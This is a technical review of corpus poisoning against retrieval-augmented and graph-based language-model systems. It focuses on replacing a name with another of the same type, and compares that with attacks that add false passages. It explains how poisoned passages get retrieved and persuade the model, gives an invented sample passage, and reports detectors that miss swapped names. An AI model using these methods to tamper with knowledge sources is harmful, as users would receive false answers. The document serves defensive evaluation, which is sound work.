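# Same-Type Name Substitution in Corpus Poisoning: How It Hides and How to Test for It

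## How a false name in a document reaches a model's answer

Corpus poisoning is tampering with the documents that a language model trains on, or consults when it answers, to change its output. Most published attacks add text to the collection, such as a fabricated web page or an extra paragraph in an encyclopedia article. In same-type substitution, also called type-preserving substitution, the attacker instead replaces a name, date or number in an existing document with another of the same kind and leaves the rest of the text alone. The result is false but reads as well as the original.

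A named entity is a specific person, place, organisation, date, number or work mentioned in a text. Its entity type is its class, which may be coarse (location) or fine (river). Named-entity recognition automatically finds these mentions and labels each with its type. Ordinary software does this with little computation. For example, *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that swaps names across a whole corpus, used a lightweight recogniser with labels such as Person, Org and Date.

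Take an invented corpus of four sentences, each on a page of its own:

> The Orlen Bridge was designed by Marta Velin.
> Marta Velin was born in Tarsk.
> The Dova Bridge was designed by Ines Korr.
> Ines Korr was born in Pelm.

A user asks where the designer of the Orlen Bridge was born. The answer is Tarsk, and it takes two sentences to get there, one for the designer and one for the birthplace. Now an attacker changes one name on the first page:

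> The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr.

The other three pages are unchanged, and the answer that follows from them is Pelm. The page that supplies that answer is accurate, so a user who checks only that page will find nothing wrong.

### One page through a RAG system

A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, and it stops growing when training stops. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold.

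Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into chunks of a workable size for retrieval. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), with some overlap between chunks, and sometimes splits a thought in half. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that large chunks bury the central point, while small ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. These vectors make up the index. The altered bridge sentence goes into it like any other, because neither splitting nor embedding includes a check of whether a sentence is true.

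When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and scores every chunk against it. If Q is the question, T a chunk, and f the embedding function for each, the score is

s(Q, T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The system keeps the k best chunks, often five or ten. Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that examines question and chunk together and reorders the list. The name swap should do little damage at either stage, because the altered sentence still contains "Orlen Bridge" and still concerns who designed it.

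Finally, the system puts the question and the surviving chunks into one prompt, and the model writes an answer using the chunks and its parametric knowledge. Nobody has trained a model on the Orlen Bridge, so here the answer depends on the chunks. For a famous bridge, the model's parametric knowledge may include the right designer, and the answer may then give either that name or the one in the chunks.

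Newer systems often use an agent. Tang and colleagues explain that the model in these systems decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, instead of following steps a designer fixed in advance. An agent working on the bridge question would probably look up the designer first and then search for that person's birthplace. After the swap, its second search uses the false name, Ines Korr, and leads to a genuine page.

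### Graphs and training data

GraphRAG is a form of RAG that turns the documents into a graph of entities and relations, then retrieves from that graph. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The system splits the documents into chunks, as before. A language model extracts triples from each chunk, so the first bridge sentence becomes (Orlen Bridge, designed by, Marta Velin). The system merges the triples into one graph, divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and generates a summary of each community. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant summaries and the model answers from them.

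By then, the original wording is mostly gone. Microsoft GraphRAG begins its search by comparing the question with descriptions of entities in the graph, not with chunks of text. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) uses this difference to explain why one common way of planting passages is less effective there. A swapped name easily survives the conversion. The Orlen Bridge, which was linked to Velin and through it to Tarsk, is now linked to Korr and through it to Pelm, and a generated summary may repeat the false link in different words.

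Poisoned training data change the model's parameters, whereas a poisoned RAG corpus changes answers without any retraining (*ToxicRAG*, 2026). An operator who finds the false designer in a RAG corpus can correct the page and rebuild the index, but correcting the page doesn't change a model that has already learned the false designer from its training data.

A quick correction at the source doesn't always help either. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) distinguished datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads afresh, from those built from periodic snapshots, as with Wikipedia. A bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in the snapshot, even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

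### PoisonedRAG: adding a passage

In the standard case of corpus poisoning, the attacker adds passages to the collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who picks a question and a false answer to it, and can add a few passages. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model that answers. In the harder of the paper's two settings, the attacker cannot access the retriever either.

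They derived two conditions that each passage has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the top k chunks for the question, since otherwise the model never receives it. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the false answer when it is the only context supplied. The design follows directly from this. Each passage has one part for each condition, and in the harder setting the first part is simply the question itself, on the reasoning that nothing resembles a question more closely. The second part is a short text, about thirty words by default, that asserts the false answer. For the bridge corpus an injected passage could be:

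> Where was the designer of the Orlen Bridge born? Marta Velin, who designed the Orlen Bridge, was born in Pelm.

Adding this to the four true sentences can also produce the answer "Pelm". But the page that places Velin's birth in Tarsk is still in the corpus and still relevant to the question, so the model may receive both claims. The name swap also leaves the Tarsk page in place, but the corpus no longer connects Velin with the bridge.

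Zou and colleagues added five passages per question to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts and obtained the attacker's answer on 97% of 100 test questions. They tested PaLM 2, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, so the figure is dated, though their comparisons of different planted texts are less so. Planting only the question filled every retrieval slot, but the attack worked just 3% of the time. Planting only the false assertion filled about half the slots, and the attack worked 69% of the time. Retrieval alone therefore achieves almost nothing, while a plain false statement on the right subject often succeeds even without the question attached.

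The number of planted texts also matters. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received only planted texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts retrieved outnumber those with the correct answer. They checked 50 questions from the same benchmark and found that for most, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer. Their own attack uses a single passage but depends on the same two conditions, and *ShieldRAG* (2026), a recent defence, still starts from them.

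Poisoning may also be harder in a realistic pipeline than in the original test. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. At a chunk size of 128, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.319, while a passage needed about 0.70 to get past the reranker reliably. This is a little hard to reconcile with the original design, whose passages fit whole into a chunk of that size if the unit is tokens. The result probably applies more to longer poisoned documents.

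All these results are attack success rates, the share of questions on which an attack counts as having worked, but papers define success differently. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. This matches human judgement fairly well. With GPT-4 it gave a success rate of 97%, compared with 92% when people read the answers. Xiao and colleagues count a success whenever the true answer is missing, so the reply "the documents do not say" is a successful attack under their definition but a failed one under Zou and colleagues'.

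The second definition also needs a baseline. In Zou and colleagues' main test, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly before any attack, so a count of missing true answers would have started at around 30%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn against ranking headline rates from different papers, because their targets, attacker budgets and assumptions differ.

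### Adding documents and editing them

PoisonedRAG needs permission to add text to the corpus. Permission to change someone else's text, which the swap on the Orlen Bridge page needs, is often harder to get.

Early research on automated fact-checking distinguished between adding documents to the evidence and changing existing ones. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) tested both, calling them "adversarial addition" and "adversarial modification", but its modification attack inserted generated text into existing documents and did not swap names. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) made a more useful distinction, between access to add evidence and access to replace it. Against the fact-checking models of the time, attackers had to replace true evidence to hide it, but they could plant false evidence just by adding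 it, even with the true evidence still in place.

An "edit" can add text or replace it. Zou and colleagues treat a malicious edit to a Wikipedia page as a way of injecting text, which is accurate if the edit only adds a sentence. Same-type substitution requires removing the true name. An attacker who can only add text might upload a doctored copy of the bridge page, but the genuine page would remain alongside it.

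Recent papers differ on whether an attacker can change existing documents. *InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who "cannot modify existing benign documents or delete them". Nie and colleagues let the attacker "insert or modify" documents, though the attack they define only inserts them. Wen and colleagues allow only edits to existing text. One of their attacks on GraphRAG changed 48 words in a corpus of 94,496. This shows how small a harmful edit can be, but it doesn't measure the effect of name swaps, because the edits freely rewrote facts and tone.

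The kind of access an attacker has depends on the source. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as the usual public routes, and company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as the usual private ones. An outsider can publish a page for a crawler to find but usually cannot alter a page on another organisation's site. An insider with editing rights on the company wiki can overwrite a name in seconds. The supplier of an imported dataset can change anything in it before delivery, and the recipient may never have had the original.

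### What an evaluator has to find out

The first step is to establish who can add documents to each source and who can overwrite them, because a single answer for the whole collection will usually be wrong. If no untrusted person can overwrite the bridge page or supply an altered version of it, a name swap on that page is not a realistic threat, and planted passages deserve attention instead.

Where overwriting is possible, an altered sentence such as "The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr" still has to pass as genuine to any readers and filters the collection has, including filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A sentence that passes may still do no harm, because no question retrieves it or because the model answers correctly from memory. The evaluator therefore has to test separately whether the change alters answers, using questions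 that users really ask and comparing the number of wrong answers with the number from the clean corpus.

The four altered bridge sentences do not contradict one another, so a check limited to those sentences will not detect the change. The check needs another source on the bridge or an earlier version of the page. Little research has focused on protecting documents before retrieval. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 describe attacks that begin in the stored material at this stage. Only four of the 56 defence papers deal mainly with protecting that material or tracing faults back to it.

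## Why a name of the same type fits the sentence, and when it does not

"The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr" reads naturally because "designed by" usually precedes the name of a person or a firm, and Ines Korr is a person. If the attacker had used Pelm, the name of a town, most readers would have thought the sentence was a mistake.

Linguists call this kind of restriction a selectional preference. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) defines it as the tendency of particular verbs to take nouns with specific meanings as their subject or object. "Drink", "sip" and "gulp" all take liquids. Some verbs restrict their nouns much more than others. "Pluck" needs a tangible object, while almost anything can follow "mention". Prepositions restrict what follows them too. A place or a year can follow "born in", but not a person.

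It is possible to measure how strongly a verb restricts its nouns. *Plausibility Vaccine* (2025) follows earlier work in treating the preference as the information that a verb gives about the class of noun accompanying it. If P(c) is the share of class c among nouns in general, and P(c | v) its share among the nouns that occur with the verb v, the usual formula for the strength of the preference is

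S(v) = Σ_c P(c | v) log [ P(c | v) / P(c) ].

The value is zero for a verb that takes the same mixture of nouns as the language at large, and it rises as the mixture narrows. The formula includes only classes, not individuals. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that in models that work this way, once "person" is the preferred subject of "breathe", every kind of person gets the same score. Velin and Korr would therefore get equal scores as the designer of the bridge. The sentence restricts the class of the name, but whether it is true depends on which individual is named.

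A name can belong to the class a verb selects and still fit the sentence badly. *STRIVE* (2026) separates selectional preference from thematic fit, which is how well a particular noun suits the role in context, and from the plausibility of the whole event. Ines Korr fits on all three counts, because nobody knows anything about her that would make her an unlikely bridge designer. "Mary Quant designed the Golden Gate Bridge" meets the verb's selectional preference, but anyone who knows Quant as a fashion designer will doubt it. Obscure names are therefore safer for an attacker than famous ones, at least with human readers.

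### Four ways to choose the replacement

The best-known ratings of swapped names come from research that did not involve an attacker. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) studies whether a model answers from a passage or from what it learned in training when the two disagree. This required many passages that contradict what models learned. The paper's software takes a question, a passage and the answer, and uses a named-entity recogniser to keep only the cases where the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage.

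They tried four policies for choosing the new name and illustrated them with a passage about the gates of heaven, "guarded by Saint Peter (the keeper of the 'keys to the kingdom')". Human graders assessed 80 to 100 examples per policy, all built from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset.

| Policy | Where the new name comes from | Saint Peter becomes | Rated fluent | Rated correct |
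|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | No change | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Popularity | Wikidata, same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Wikidata's other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | Other answers in the dataset, same type | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | Other answers in the dataset, different type | the United Nations | 16% | Not rated |

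Graders judged fluency by whether the new name fit grammatically in its passage. To assess correctness, they highlighted the words that answered the question, and Longpre and colleagues compared those words with the planted name.

The corpus and type-swap policies draw on the same pool of answers and differ only in whether the type matches, so the drop from 84% to 16% is good evidence that matching type is the main reason a substitute fits the sentence. The 16% that survived probably appear where more than one type is acceptable, such as after "born in", which can take a place or a year.

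But a shared type doesn't guarantee that a name fits the sentence. The popularity and corpus policies both keep the type, yet they differ by 14 points. With about 90 examples per row, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 75% to 90% for corpus and from 93% to 99% for popularity, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is that the popularity policy draws tidy names from Wikidata, whereas the corpus policy draws on the dataset's answers, which include fragments such as "1000 sq metres". Another is that the two policies may have been rated on different mixes of types. In their experiments on models, Longpre and colleagues used the popularity policy only for people, whose names are probably the easiest to exchange. If the rated examples were also all people, the 98% is weak evidence about dates or organisations, and quoting it as the fluency of same-type substitution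 in general could mislead.

Graders accepted fewer of the replacements in the alias row than false names from Wikidata, even though the aliases are true. This is because some aliases are nicknames or old forms that suit only certain contexts.

All these figures measure grammar, so a sentence in which Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven counts as fluent, although few readers would believe it. The graders were also looking directly at the replaced name, which an ordinary reader has no reason to do. An evaluator therefore can't use the ratings to estimate how many readers would notice a swap in normal use.

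### The traces a swap can leave

A name can suit its own place in the sentence and still clash with something else on the page. Suppose the page on the Orlen Bridge were longer, and said that the bridge crosses the river Sael, that Marta Velin was born in 1931, and that she was 38 when it opened in 1969. A careless swap could then leave any of these traces:

| Trace | Example after the swap | What a program could test |
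|---|---|---|
| Wrong fine type | "The bridge crosses Pelm", where Pelm is a town | The place's fine type, in a gazetteer |
| Pronoun gender | "Tomas Reld designed it. She was 38 when it opened." | The pronoun against a record of the person |
| Age and date | "Born in 1951, she was 38 when it opened in 1969." | The arithmetic |
| Short form unchanged | "Ines Korr designed it. Velin was 38." | Surnames with no full name on the page |
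| Neighbouring place | "the town of Pelm, in Tarsk County" | Whether the town is in that county |
| Name already present | "Ines Korr beat Ines Korr to the contract." | The same name twice in one sentence |
| Description of the original | "Ines Korr, who never worked outside Tarsk" | Only with outside knowledge of Korr |
| Meaning of the name | "The Velin Medal honours Ines Korr." | Some cases, by comparing the two names |

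Coarse type labels can produce substitutes that don't fit the sentence. In one of Longpre and colleagues' passages, "3.2 million" farmers became "1000 sq metres farmers", because a count and an area are both labelled as numbers. In another, the Jordan became the "His Airness River", evidently because the software mistook the river for Michael Jordan and looked up his nickname. Longpre and colleagues suggest finer types, which would catch the first error but not the second, where the software misidentified the entity.

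**Neighbouring names.** Place names often come in pairs, such as a city and its state, and a swap tends to change only one of them. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) prints a passage in which the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". The software replaced "Chicago" wherever it occurred, even inside longer names, so the Chicago White Sox became the Amritsar White Sox. A gazetteer would flag "Amritsar, Illinois", but it must be thorough enough not to flag real towns such as Paris, Illinois.

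Careful renaming changes related names together. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) builds a fictional counterpart to part of Wikidata to separate a model's reasoning from its memory. It renames Toronto as Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. It also moves every date forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the intervals between them. Awards from 2004 are therefore dated 2043, which is harmless in a fictional benchmark but would immediately reveal tampering in a supposedly factual corpus.

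Short forms and related words left over from the original name are probably the most common trace of a substitution. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) needed to replace one entity in each of 682 passages as an experimental control. Replacing only the exact string left another form of the same name in about a third of items. "Catholicism" also appeared as "Catholic" 164 times, "Judaism" as "Jewish" 70 times, and "BBC" as "British Broadcasting Corporation" 14 times. A simple search also took "cathedrals" for a form of "Catholicism", so they had to check a list of candidate variants by hand. A checker that searches for leftover forms will raise the same false alarms.

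**Descriptions.** A description that fits only the original is harder to test for, because nothing in its wording is wrong. Ho and colleagues show a passage from an existing dataset in which "autonomic" has replaced "somatic" at the first mention of a kind of motor neuron. The text goes on to list the alpha, beta and gamma types, which are somatic. Few readers other than biologists would notice. Measurements can also identify the original entity. Gu and colleagues left figures such as heights out of their renaming because, for example, a mountain with an invented name and a height of 8,848 metres is still recognisably Everest.

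Gu and colleagues tested for this automatically. They gave a language model each renamed page, told it that the page described a real entity under a false name, and asked it to name the entity. They removed every page whose real subject the model identified. The test took about 15,500 calls and cost $188, a little over one cent per call. An evaluator could adapt it by hiding the name on a page, asking a model who or what the page describes, and comparing the answer with the hidden name. This would work only for subjects the model knows from training.

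A name of the same type may not fit when the sentence is about the name itself. Longpre and colleagues' software changed a passage explaining that "El Pollo Loco" means "The Crazy Chicken" to say that it means "Chile". No choice of entity type could have prevented this, because the replaced phrase is a translation. Things named after people pose a similar problem. Gu and colleagues point out that a page about the chemical element einsteinium still reveals Einstein's name after he is renamed, and they removed pages where this could happen.

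A program can easily test dates, duplicate names and leftover surnames. Testing pronouns and places requires reference data, and testing descriptions requires knowledge of the subject. Any of these tests will also flag honest mistakes, so a hit is a reason to check the page's history but doesn't prove tampering. A clean result is even weaker evidence that no name was swapped, because a short entry in a real reference work, like the four-sentence corpus, often has few details that a swapped name could contradict.

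### What an automated quality audit covers

Datasets of altered passages often come with impressive quality figures, but these are not evidence that the text reads well. Ju and colleagues made 99,094 passages with swapped names from two older question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, to train models to follow the documents they receive. Software picked each replacement from a bank of 76,953 names in eight types, such as person, organisation and date, and required its length to be between 0.3 and 3 times that of the original. About 57% of the source questions yielded a usable passage. Most of the others failed because the answer matched no recognised named entity.

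For the audit, Ju and colleagues drew 200 items at random, and all of them passed four checks: the new name was in the passage, the old name was gone, the text had changed, and its overall length was still reasonable.

This result was nearly certain in advance. The software had already discarded any passage that lacked the new name or had not changed. It also replaced every occurrence of the old name, and swapping names of similar length rarely changes a passage's length much. The audit confirms that the software works as designed, but a passage containing "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass all four checks. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not assess fluency or naturalness. They also say the audit showed no effect from pronouns that the software leaves unchanged, but none of the four checks covers pronouns.

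The sample also came only from the SQuAD half of the dataset. One of the paper's three examples, from the TriviaQA half, gives "Sri Lanka" as the new answer to a question about the rufiyaa, but prints the altered text as "The rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives". The error may be in the table rather than the data, and checking the TriviaQA half would have settled which.

Similarly, after Ho and colleagues put an existing dataset through three rounds of automated checks, human readers still found three kinds of defect. One was a film festival in "the city of Ear, Ohio", where "Ear" had replaced "Cleveland" but the state was unchanged.

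### Ratings of altered text since 2025

Newer ratings suggest that a replacement name of the same type usually fits the sentence, but often doesn't. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, describes software that finds personal information in 35 languages, and considered swapping names to vary its training text. On 140 test sentences, 97 replacements (69%) passed review when the software drew a name at random from those of the same language and type, and 107 (76%) passed when it chose a name that had occurred in a similar sentence. Names that a small model invented letter by letter did worst, with only 58 to 63 passing.

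Graehl's system distinguishes 29 main types, compared with five for Longpre and colleagues, yet about three in ten random replacements still failed. The two acceptance rates aren't directly comparable, because the languages and the standards of review differ, but they make it doubtful that finer types alone would eliminate the failures. Graehl also observes that the more closely a replacement has to match the sentence and its labels, the fewer names remain, until only the original is left. An attacker has the same problem, though mainly on pages that say a lot about their subject.

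Most other recent ratings cover text that a model wrote or rewrote, so they are at best a near comparison. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score contradictory passages from three datasets on a scale from 0 to 5. Passages from WikiContradict, which consists of real Wikipedia text, scored 4.39 for naturalness and 4.72 for realism, meaning whether the situation seemed plausible. Passages from ECON, where researchers had introduced the contradictions artificially, scored almost the same for naturalness (4.36) but clearly lower for realism (4.00). The scores come from a single model on a small sample, but they are a good reason to ask reviewers about naturalness and realism separately.

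*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used a questionnaire for a similar check. Three people rated each of a set of rewritten online posts, which averaged 4.22 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.38 for coherence. The raters also answered a question about whether anything in the story seemed broken, with mismatched pronouns, impossible roles and contradictory relationships as examples. These resemble the traces that a name swap leaves, so an evaluator could reuse the question almost unchanged.

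Renamed text can be very consistent if someone puts in the effort. Two researchers checked 798 facts on 28 of Gu and colleagues' pages and found no inconsistency. But a language model had written those pages from scratch, using a list of renamed facts. An attacker who replaces names in someone else's text leaves the rest of it unchanged, and it may contradict the new names.

### Languages in which names change their surroundings

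The fluency ratings from Longpre and colleagues and the passages from Ju and colleagues are both in English. English makes this tactic easy because a name keeps the same form as subject, as object and after a preposition, and the words around it seldom depend on it. Exceptions, such as the choice between "a" and "an" or the article in "the United Nations", are common enough to matter in experiments. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2022) that swapping entities can damage the grammar of a passage. When a model answers worse after a swap, bad grammar may be part of the reason.

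In other languages, a name often affects the form of the words around it, or changes form itself. French has "en France" but "au Japon", and German has "in Frankreich" but "in der Schweiz". In Russian, Moscow is "Moskva" as the subject of a sentence and "Moskve" after the preposition meaning "in", and a past-tense verb takes a different ending for a woman than for a man. Replacing Marta Velin with Tomas Reld as the subject of such a verb would therefore leave the wrong ending, even on a page with no pronouns.

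Builders of multilingual test sets have to plan for this. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geographical questions in many languages, uses sentence templates with gaps for names. Its instructions for comparing corrections of the templates are to ignore articles, possessives and endings that depend on the name, because a later step fills them in.

A grammar checker is therefore more useful for catching crude swaps in a Russian or German collection than in an English one. It will not stop an attacker who has a language model rewrite the whole sentence around the new name, since current models handle agreement well in widely used languages. But that rewriting changes more than the name, so anyone with an earlier version of the page can find more differences.

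## How replacing names differs from adding false passages

An attacker who wants a system to name Ines Korr as the designer of the Orlen Bridge can replace Marta Velin's name with Korr's on the existing page, or add a new passage that credits Korr. Both put the same false claim into the corpus, but they require different access and leave different traces.

| | Replacing a name | Adding a passage |
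|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to overwrite the page, or control of the copy that the system receives | Permission to add any document that the system will index |
| Extra text | None | From about 30 words to a whole article |
| Source and search rank | The page keeps its address, age, links and most of its wording | A new document starts without a history and has to compete for a place |
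| True statement | Disappears from that page but may survive on others | Remains in the corpus |
| Choice of false answer | Free for a fact on the page, limited for an answer that depends on other pages | Free |
| Trace | A difference from earlier versions of the page | An extra document that conflicts with existing ones |

The attacker keeps the page's search rank but may not reach some readers. Someone who asks what Marta Velin designed may no longer get the bridge page, because her name isn't on it.

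Replacing a name removes the true statement from the corpus only if no other document repeats it. If a newspaper article in the corpus also credits Velin, the altered page conflicts with it. Consistent substitution, which replaces every mention of an entity across the corpus with the same name, would remove the conflict, but the attacker would need write access to every source that mentions her. Partial substitution changes only some mentions, so the system may retrieve both names, as it may after an attacker adds a false passage.

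Swapping names also gives an attacker less control over answers that need a second page. Putting Korr on the bridge page can only produce the answer Pelm, the birthplace given on her own page. An attacker who wanted a different town would have to find someone born there who has a page in the corpus, or alter Korr's page as well. If the replacement has no page, the system may reply that it doesn't know. An added passage can name any town, so adding one is usually easier for an outsider who wants a particular false answer.

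### What gives an added passage away

An added passage has to appear in the search results and then change the model's answer, and text written for those purposes often looks odd. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) says that unnatural phrasing, excessive repetition and openly adversarial claims can make an effective passage easy to identify. PoisonedRAG's five passages, for example, all open with the user's question. Few genuine reference pages open with a question, so a program can easily flag those that do.

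A general-purpose detector may still miss added false passages. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested their own attack by asking GPT-4o mini to pick out poisoned documents in a biomedical collection. It caught every document from two methods that optimise a passage by changing individual words or fragments, and 28% of those that contained instructions to the model. It caught only 1.1% of PoisonedRAG's passages, even though they began with the question. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one may do better, but a fluent false statement contains few clues for any detector that sees only the text.

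A swapped name gives a detector even less to find than an added false passage does. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector against four kinds of tampering in the same collection. The detector looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and documents unlike the others retrieved. It then combines these signals with a check of whether the documents support the answer.

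| Tampering | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Instruction added to the document | 100% |
| Contradicting statement added | 53% |
| False qualifiers or hedges | 20% |
| Name or number replaced | 0% |

Each test had only about 15 tampered documents, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. Each question also had one designated source document, so the check between documents probably had little to compare. The ranking still makes sense, because inserting an instruction or contradiction adds text that the detector can find. Giri and colleagues did not measure whether any of the tampering changed the model's answers.

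### Passages that explain away the true answer

An added passage often reaches the model alongside a genuine one that contradicts it. Two attacks from 2026 counter this by including the true answer in the false passage and falsely arguing that it is wrong.

*DenialRAG* uses one passage of at most 100 words. The passage gives the false answer, names the true one, explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong, and ends by appealing to some record or institution. For the bridge, it would credit Korr and explain that old guidebooks had confused her with Velin. In a test on four models, passages that named the true answer succeeded more often, even though naming it might remind a model that it was correct. The full passage succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with about two-thirds when it denied the true answer without naming it and 58% when it had no denial.

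The advantage disappeared on GPT-5.5, which was not among those four models. DenialRAG averaged 40% across three sets of questions, about the same as a single PoisonedRAG passage (41%). An attack by Zhang and colleagues, which presents the false answer as a recent update, averaged 79%. *DenialRAG* suggests, plausibly, that a strong model can check a denial against its parametric knowledge but can't use that knowledge to rule out a change since training. However, an update story only suits facts that can change. The designer of a bridge that opened in 1969 can't, so the attacker would have to claim that the accepted answer was a mistake.

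These rates probably overstate how often a user would be misled. DenialRAG follows Zou and colleagues' scoring, which would count the reply "Marta Velin, although one source credits Ines Korr" as a success for the attacker. A passage that discusses both names makes such replies more likely.

*ToxicRAG* uses a longer story. Its passage acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, newly catalogued studio contracts show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. Grant was also in the film, so his name would suit a simple swap too, but the story around it makes the passage conspicuous. By default, the attack specifies 15 authorities in a passage of no more than 220 words. That many endorsements of a casting credit ought to make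 a reader suspicious, but the paper reports no test of whether they do.

ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and on which of four small models answered. The test corpora were unusually favourable to the attacker. One held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of the retrievable passages were false. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, in the largest corpus, with 9,139 genuine passages. The question sets differ in other ways, so corpus size may not be the whole reason, but these results don't justify expecting 91% in a collection of millions.

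Both stories can be searched for, because each puts the true name and a denial of it in the same passage. DenialRAG's quality check looks for words such as "misconception" and "previously cited". An evaluator can search for the same wording near important names, though the search will also return honest corrections. A swapped page contains no such wording, and some added passages don't either. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) uses a single document that avoids openly disputing the true answer, and the attacker screens it for coherence and readability before planting it.

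### Attacks between the two tactics

Some attacks, such as the one in *Confundo* (2026), hide false text in documents that seem harmless. The paper argues that earlier attacks worked only when documents were too short for the system to split. Splitting a longer document can separate the false claim from the words meant to get it retrieved. A swapped name is less vulnerable to this because it sits in a sentence that already answers the question.

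The MIRAGE attack, first published in December 2025 and unrelated to a defence of the same name, comes closer to a name swap. A language model lists the factual claims in a genuine article, replaces one or more with false ones, and rewrites the article in the same tone and structure. The attack then adds questions that different kinds of user might ask, and revises the text for up to 20 rounds using feedback from a stand-in retriever and a stand-in answering model. The attacker adds the result to the corpus as a new document. To a reader it looks like an edited version of the genuine article, but the original is still in the corpus.

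Chen, He and colleagues tested a version that changes one fact and another that changes facts throughout the article. Their printed success rates cover only the trials in which the system retrieved the false article. Over all 1,000 trials per collection, the rates are lower:

| Collection | One fact changed | Facts changed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 59.3% | 18.8% |
| Financial reports | 95.5% | 17.3% |
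| Articles on notable events | 74.8% | 15.7% |

Falsifying a whole article was much less effective because one document had to be retrieved for and answer questions on many points. A minimal version of the single-fact attack, without the added questions or rounds of revision, succeeded in only about 24% of the biomedical trials. Adding an altered copy of an article is therefore a poor substitute for overwriting the original, unless the attacker puts a lot of work into the copy.

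In the biomedical trials, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time whether the system retrieved 5 documents or 20. With 20, which would include more genuine documents, the false article was less persuasive when retrieved, but the system retrieved it more often.

MIRAGE also shows that fluency no longer separates added documents from edited ones. The GPT-4o mini detector flagged only 2.6% of MIRAGE's articles, and their perplexity was close to that of genuine text. A better clue to an added document is a similar article in the corpus that contradicts it on a fact.

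An added passage can look even more like a name swap in a graph. *GraphRAG under Fire* describes an attack that adds a rival relation, linking an entity to a false partner of the same type. In the bridge corpus, the graph would contain both "Orlen Bridge, designed by, Marta Velin" and "Orlen Bridge, designed by, Ines Korr". Because the genuine relation remains, the system may detect the inconsistency. The attack therefore adds an explanation that places the two relations in a time order, which tends to make the system select the false one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, extend this approach by inventing a history that leads from the true fact to the false one.

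Chen, Li and colleagues also tried three older tactics on graph systems: replacing words, adding instructions and adding PoisonedRAG-style passages. All three performed poorly, and the success rate of the passages fell by as much as 80% compared with ordinary RAG. This is weak evidence about swapping names to make a sentence false, because their example of a replacement changes "New York is in the United States" to "New York is in North America", which is still true.

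### Graph attacks and passages on one system

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, November 2026) compares two attacks on the same corpus, with the same model and scoring rule. The system was LightRAG, an open-source design that retrieves from text chunks and a graph built from them. The corpus was UK building guidance, and the 150 questions were about details such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

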